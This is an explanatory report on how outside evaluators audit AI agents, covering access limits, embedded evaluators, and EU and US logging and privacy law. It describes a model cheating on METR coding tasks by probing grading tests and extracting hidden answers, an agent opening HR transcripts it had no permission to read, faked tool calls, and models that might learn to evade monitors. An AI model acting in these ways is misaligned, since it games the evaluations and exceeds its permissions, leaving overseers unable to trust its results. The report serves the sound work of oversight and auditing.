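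*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how far the auditor has to rely on the company's word. It places the best current practice at the lowest of four levels. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that would do this auditing, so they have an interest in its growth.

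Evaluators who have no agreement with a company have to rely mostly on what it publishes about its agents. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, found no published internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Safety tests of the underlying model can't fully fill this gap, because an agent's tools and instructions change what it can do.

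### Three results from one test

METR's (2026) measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, shows how much a result can depend on seeing the steps. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the estimate depends on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

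| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. They depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 16 hours, and the model completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. These tasks alone would suggest a time horizon below, equal to or above 16 hours, respectively. In the actual evaluation, discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

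OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, its raw reasoning trace and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. It also provided guidance on its Codex harness and an updated set of answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR doesn't explain in its post how it detected the cheating. In one example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Both should leave evidence in the submissions and commands, so an evaluator running its own harness might detect such cheating without the reasoning trace. The trace would help more in doubtful cases, such as when a model came across an answer while looking for something else. An evaluator that saw only the final scores would probably have reported something close to the highest figure.

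The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, may also be wrong. It is too high if METR missed some cheating, and too low if the model could have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

METR was reassured that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported incidents. But it would worry if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary test before release can't show whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

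### Scoring the actions alone

GroundEval, the test that compares an agent's searches and retrievals with a written list, works without a reasoning trace. It scores the agent's answer and its path to that answer separately. In his main experiment, Flynt put 96 questions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro about an invented company with 22,530 recorded events. The questions concerned what an employee could have known, whether one event caused another, and whether something had failed to happen.

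The model did badly, with average answer scores of 0.214, 0.063 and 0.359 out of 1 on the three kinds of question. On the second and third kinds, it scored higher when it had only the question and no access to the company's records. Searching the records therefore didn't ensure that it found the right evidence.

In one run, the agent had to decide whether an HR employee could have known about a design discussion. It opened transcripts that HR staff had no permission to read. It reasoned that she must have access because she had attended a meeting with the same people. GroundEval recorded seven violations. The bank could use the same method to catch an agent that opens another customer's file, because the bank's harness stores the tool calls.

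The published examples are weaker evidence for the method than they first appear, because none shows an agent reaching the right answer by a forbidden route, which is the failure that only a check of the steps can catch. The answers in all three of Flynt's detailed examples were wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have caught them. In the example that two AI judges marked highly, the answer scored 0.000, the path scored 0.273, and the combined score was 0.191. The judges had no key, and their marks show that confident writing can mislead a judge.

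GroundEval can't detect evidence placed in the agent's instructions before the run, because the agent never has to retrieve it. It would also miss faked tool calls and anything a tool does internally. If the provider hosts the whole agent and doesn't expose its tool calls, an outside evaluator can't use the test.

### Runs too long to read

Even an evaluator with a complete log may learn little from it. Pilditch and colleagues use the term "observability envelope" for the range of things an evaluator can reliably infer about an agent. This range narrows when final scores are uninformative, reviewers have limited time, and long tests are too expensive to repeat more than a few times. It is also hard to tell whether a result came from the model or from its harness.

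Their tool, Transect, places the events of a run on one timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as when the agent launched a sub-agent, without a language model. Others use a model to label the agent's activities, choosing from a fixed list. In the research run described earlier, the model labelled each of the lead agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs.

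Only two of those outputs were mainly about forming hypotheses, according to the labels. The agents used about three-quarters of the tokens to write and review the manuscript. Transect also found 922 links in which one agent session read a file that another had written, which helps a reviewer follow work from one agent to another. It couldn't determine the purpose of 558 of those links.

Five matching labels can still be wrong. The agent may also have formed hypotheses while doing something else, or in reasoning that the log didn't capture. Transect helps evaluators who have more text than they can read, but it can't recover steps that a company has withheld.

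### Secure rooms and agreed redactions

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

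Other industries handle such risks by letting auditors read documents in a room on the company's premises. The company can give them temporary accounts, limit them to the files they need and log what they open. Casper and colleagues propose letting evaluators run any analysis on the model itself through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. Without reading the traces, an evaluator could ask the AI whether the reasoning in 10,000 runs ever mentions avoiding a monitor. But the evaluator would first need to test the AI on examples with known answers, since METR's reading agents made errors when analysing the Hugging Face transcripts.

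Redactions are easier to trust when someone independent has seen what the company removed. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR drew on five passages withheld from the public and on answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to tell readers when its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

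Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence. Answering questions about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato said that the published version omitted some longer extracts from the reasoning trace, but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions or tone.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post on the evaluation. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

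### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

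Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR's terms at Anthropic, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports them, are broader than Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

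| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
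| Control over publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| The evaluator's right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive records of training runs, including available reasoning traces and rewards. Apollo will check four claims, including that reasoning behind an attempt to subvert controls would be detectable. It favours organising assessments around a developer's safety claims. This gives the evaluator something definite to disprove, but faults outside the agreed claims may go unexamined.

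METR will have more freedom in its work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

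The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman promised. The published terms support him, since employees doing safety research don't normally have to agree in advance which claims they may investigate. OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people.

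Even METR's access at Anthropic has important gaps. A model's architecture affects how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, so an evaluator who can't examine the architecture is less able to judge whether a reasoning trace is complete. METR also can't see customer data, so it can't read the bank's disputes, though it could test the model on invented ones. An evaluator hired by the bank could read the real disputes but not the raw reasoning, so neither evaluator could check the whole hotel case.

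### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Non-disclosure terms do the most damage when they let a company choose which findings become public. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews and find serious problems in 20, and companies block 10 of those 20 reports. The public sees 90 reports, and only 11% of them describe a serious problem, although the true rate is 20%. If evaluators could announce every review in advance, readers would at least know that ten reports were missing.

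The right to describe an evaluation's limits is therefore more valuable than the right to publish every detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. It matters because OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week and no record proved it, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

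Money and the prospect of future access can also influence evaluators, even when nothing in their contracts does. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

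METR is less exposed to this pressure because it raises money elsewhere, including commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It still depends on the companies for access. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that companies can't choose auditors for their leniency, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also propose an independent body to oversee auditors.

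The companies currently choose their evaluators. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over publication. Anthropic became more open as negotiations continued. Without a legal requirement for audits, either company could decline to renew an evaluator's access after a critical report.

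## What does the law require to be logged, disclosed or deleted?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to specifying what an AI agent's log must contain, but its logging rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection law already applies to agents and mostly limits what companies may keep. Suppose the bank also has customers in the EU, so it has to follow both.

### Logging under the AI Act

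The EU AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk AI systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, help monitor it after release, and help the deployer oversee its operation.

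The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The bank built its agent on its own harness, so it would probably be both the agent's provider and its deployer. The company that sells access to the model has separate duties. In the table, "the system's developer" means the provider as the Act defines it, and "the model provider" means the company that sells access to the model.

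| Duty | Who bears it | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | The system's developer | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | The developer and the deployer, each for logs it controls | At least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise | The same dates |
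| Give an authority the logs (Article 21) | The system's developer | Logs it controls, after a reasoned request | The same dates |
| Supply information and allow evaluation (Articles 91 and 92) | The model provider | Documents, other information needed to check compliance, and access to the model | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Protect confidential information (Article 78) | Authorities and others who apply the Act | Trade secrets, source code and other business information | Since 2 August 2025 |

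The high-risk rules were due in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system in service before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

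It may be hard to tell when an agent has changed that much, because its behaviour can shift without a redesign. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. The paper recommends starting with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

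### Is the bank's agent high-risk?

The bank's agent probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, in which case the bank has no duty to log under Article 12. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the sensitive areas, which include employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. In banking, the Act mainly covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness, and it excludes fraud detection. Settling a dispute over a hotel bill isn't on the list. The agent could count as high-risk if its conclusions fed into the cardholder's credit score.

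The bank's monitoring software could be high-risk even if the agent isn't. The employment category includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, so software that ranked clerks by how carefully they approved refunds would probably qualify.

According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines address agentic systems. The Commission consulted on them until 23 June 2026 and planned to adopt a final version afterwards.

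### Do "events" include reasoning and tool calls?

Article 12 doesn't define "event". It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified a match. The best guide for other systems is CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard from May 2026, which defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. The definition also includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so it could cover an identity check that the bank's agent skipped.

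The draft explains traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of how a system functioned from its logs to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. Tool calls are well suited to this check because, without a record of them, an authority couldn't tell whether the bank's agent had opened only the files it needed.

The case for including reasoning is weaker. The draft's examples of events are changes in sensor readings, performance, security status and data, which suggests its drafters had other kinds of system in mind. But if the agent refused a refund because of the cardholder's separation, an account based only on tool calls would leave out the reason. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an authority could reasonably want more for decisions about people than for routine lookups. On the most natural reading, tool calls count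 as events and raw reasoning usually doesn't, but no court has settled the question.

The bank couldn't log the raw reasoning anyway if it received only a summary and an encrypted block. Article 25(4) might help, because it requires the developer of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. If an authority decided that Article 12 covered reasoning, the bank would have a strong argument for getting the raw reasoning. Until then, the model supplier can argue that a summary is enough.

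*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the bank's case, the clerk's 11-second approval would matter as much as the agent's actions. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*, a vendor's guide, says that most companies already have logs and the question is what those logs prove. The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face case support this, though AgenticRail has a commercial interest in the answer.

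Companies may have little time between the publication of the final standards and the date the rules apply. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the European draft builds on an international standard for AI logging, and that neither was final in June. The planned publication date for the European standard is 30 May 2027. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists 14 June 2027 for the international standard. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply, but only once the EU has cited the standard in its *Official Journal*.

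### What can EU authorities demand?

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can require a model provider to supply documents and any further information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also investigate models that pose systemic risks. The Office could use these powers to obtain reasoning traces from the provider's own tests. It is less clear whether it could obtain traces from customers' runs, because Article 78 lets authorities request only what is strictly necessary.

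The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would normally include Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. The Office can inspect the company's premises, copy its records, and order it to provide access and explanations. If the company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The Office can also order the company to retain any data needed to assess compliance. The company would have to obey even if it had promised zero data retention, but the order couldn't restore text the company had already deleted. Until the high-risk rules apply, the Office can use these powers only to enforce other parts of the Act.

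The AI Office doesn't supervise the bank's agent, because the bank and the model provider are separate companies. If the agent were high-risk, the national authority that regulates the bank's financial services would normally supervise it. That authority could ask the bank for its logs, but would need the model provider's help to read the encrypted reasoning.

Article 78 requires authorities to secure confidential information and delete it when they no longer need it. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office may use what it collects in investigations only for the purposes of the Act. It may still disclose information needed to prove an infringement.

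### What data protection law limits

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers the bank's agent whether or not the agent is high-risk. It places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must use only the data that its purpose requires (data minimisation) and must not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires (storage limitation).

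When a bank's AI agent settles a dispute, the bank is the controller and the model provider acts on the bank's instructions. If the provider also keeps the text to look for misuse, it is probably a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

The most likely legal basis is legitimate interests. The company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. Preventing fraud and cyberattacks is a genuine interest, but it is harder to show that the data is necessary. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that processing isn't necessary if a company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means.

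It is harder for a provider to justify storing customers' text for 30 days now that OpenAI and Anthropic offer systems that leave the text under the customer's control. But without published detection rates, nobody outside the companies can tell whether those systems are as effective as storing the text.

If the Act's logging duties applied to the bank, it could also rely on that legal obligation as its basis under the GDPR for keeping logs. The obligation would justify keeping only the data it required, so the uncertainty over what counts as "events" would make it unclear which data the bank could keep on this basis.

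Some of the cardholder's data has stronger protection. Her payments to a pharmacy and a trade union may reveal her health and her union membership, and legitimate interests alone can't justify processing such data. An exception for legal claims may allow the bank to use the data to settle her dispute, but that exception is a weaker reason to keep another copy for checking the agent. The Omnibus extended an exception for finding and correcting bias, on conditions that include strict access controls and eventual deletion. It created no equivalent for checking whether an agent behaves safely.

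### Can one log satisfy both laws?

The laws encourage opposite choices because nobody knows in advance which step will matter. Someone worried about Article 12 would record everything, while the GDPR discourages keeping personal data just in case it proves useful. If the bank kept full logs for six months, it would hold logs of about 180,000 disputes at any time, six times as many as under a 30-day rule.

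If the AI Act and the GDPR directly conflict, the GDPR prevails. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only where data protection law doesn't provide otherwise. The bank could avoid most of the conflict by logging what the agent did without copying every record it read.

| Step | What the log could keep | What it could leave out |
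|---|---|---|
| The agent requests transactions | The tool, a customer code, the dates requested, the number of rows and a hash of the result | The payments themselves |
| It queries the hotel's system | The server, the booking reference and the fields returned | The second guest's name and the access token |
| A clerk approves the refund | A staff code and the time spent | The clerk's name |
| The agent posts the refund | The amount, the account code and the bank's confirmation | Nothing else about the cardholder's finances |

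An investigator with permission could still look up the original transactions in the bank's database, and the hash would show whether anyone had changed them. The codes would remain personal data, because the bank could link them to people.

This kind of log would work less well for records the bank doesn't hold. If the hotel's terms contained hidden instructions that misled the agent, a hash would prove that the text existed but wouldn't reveal its contents. The bank could keep such text in full for a few weeks, and longer if a monitor flagged the run. But six months may not be long enough when the harm is serious. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft logging standard calls for keeping logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

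### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, limits how far companies can use secrecy to refuse a person an explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitled CK to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet claimed that providing it would reveal a trade secret.

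The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company can't automatically refuse access to information because it is secret. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* explains that the company must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. Lawyersweek's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that a country can't pass a law that, as a rule, denies access when it would compromise a trade secret.

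A person doesn't necessarily get the full record. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the Court found that an account of every step wouldn't be concise and intelligible enough. The cardholder might therefore learn that her previous disputes counted against her without learning the bank's £200 threshold. The 40-step log would be more useful to the authority, which could check the bank's explanation against it.

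The Court didn't have to consider encrypted reasoning, which the bank may hold but only the model provider can read. The GDPR lets a data protection authority demand information from both companies, so the authority could ask the bank for the encrypted reasoning and the provider to decrypt it. The authority would still need to treat the decrypted reasoning with caution, because it may not reflect what drove the decision.

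It is also unclear whether the ruling would cover the cardholder's case. The right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and losing £180 may not be significant enough. The decision might still count as solely automated even though the clerk approved it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated an automated score as a decision when a lender relied heavily on it. Mondaq expects further questions about when and how companies should refer secrets to the authorities.

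### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 12, but some federal laws apply to particular records. An online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the reported content for a year, even if the service has a zero-retention policy. The law doesn't require the service to search for such material.

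The privacy rules under HIPAA, a US federal law, apply to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital that sends patients' records to a model provider normally needs a contract limiting how the provider can use them. For many purposes, though not for treatment, the hospital must also limit what the agent sees to the minimum necessary.

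HIPAA also requires the organizations it covers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but it doesn't specify whether an agent's reasoning counts as activity. Federal health officials can inspect relevant records when they investigate compliance. These rules generally wouldn't apply to the bank when it processes a customer's payment to a pharmacy.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely following the other two, except that it requires audits.

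| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 1 January 2028 at the earliest |

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in tests designed to elicit it does not count. The faked transcripts in the Hugging Face case came from tests of hacking ability, not deception, so it is debatable whether this exclusion would apply. A developer would also have to monitor its agents to know it had an incident to report.

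The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. An auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result.

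The developer must also give its auditor access to material reasonably necessary for the audit. If a developer's published framework promised to monitor every agent run inside the company, the auditor would need at least a sample of the monitoring records to check that promise. The auditor would have a weaker case for reading customers' disputes, which the audit may not need. No audit has yet tested how far this access extends, including whether it covers raw reasoning traces.

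In its overview of the law, the technology reseller Carahsoft says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer large enough to need an audit, a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so a company with something serious to hide might prefer to pay it.
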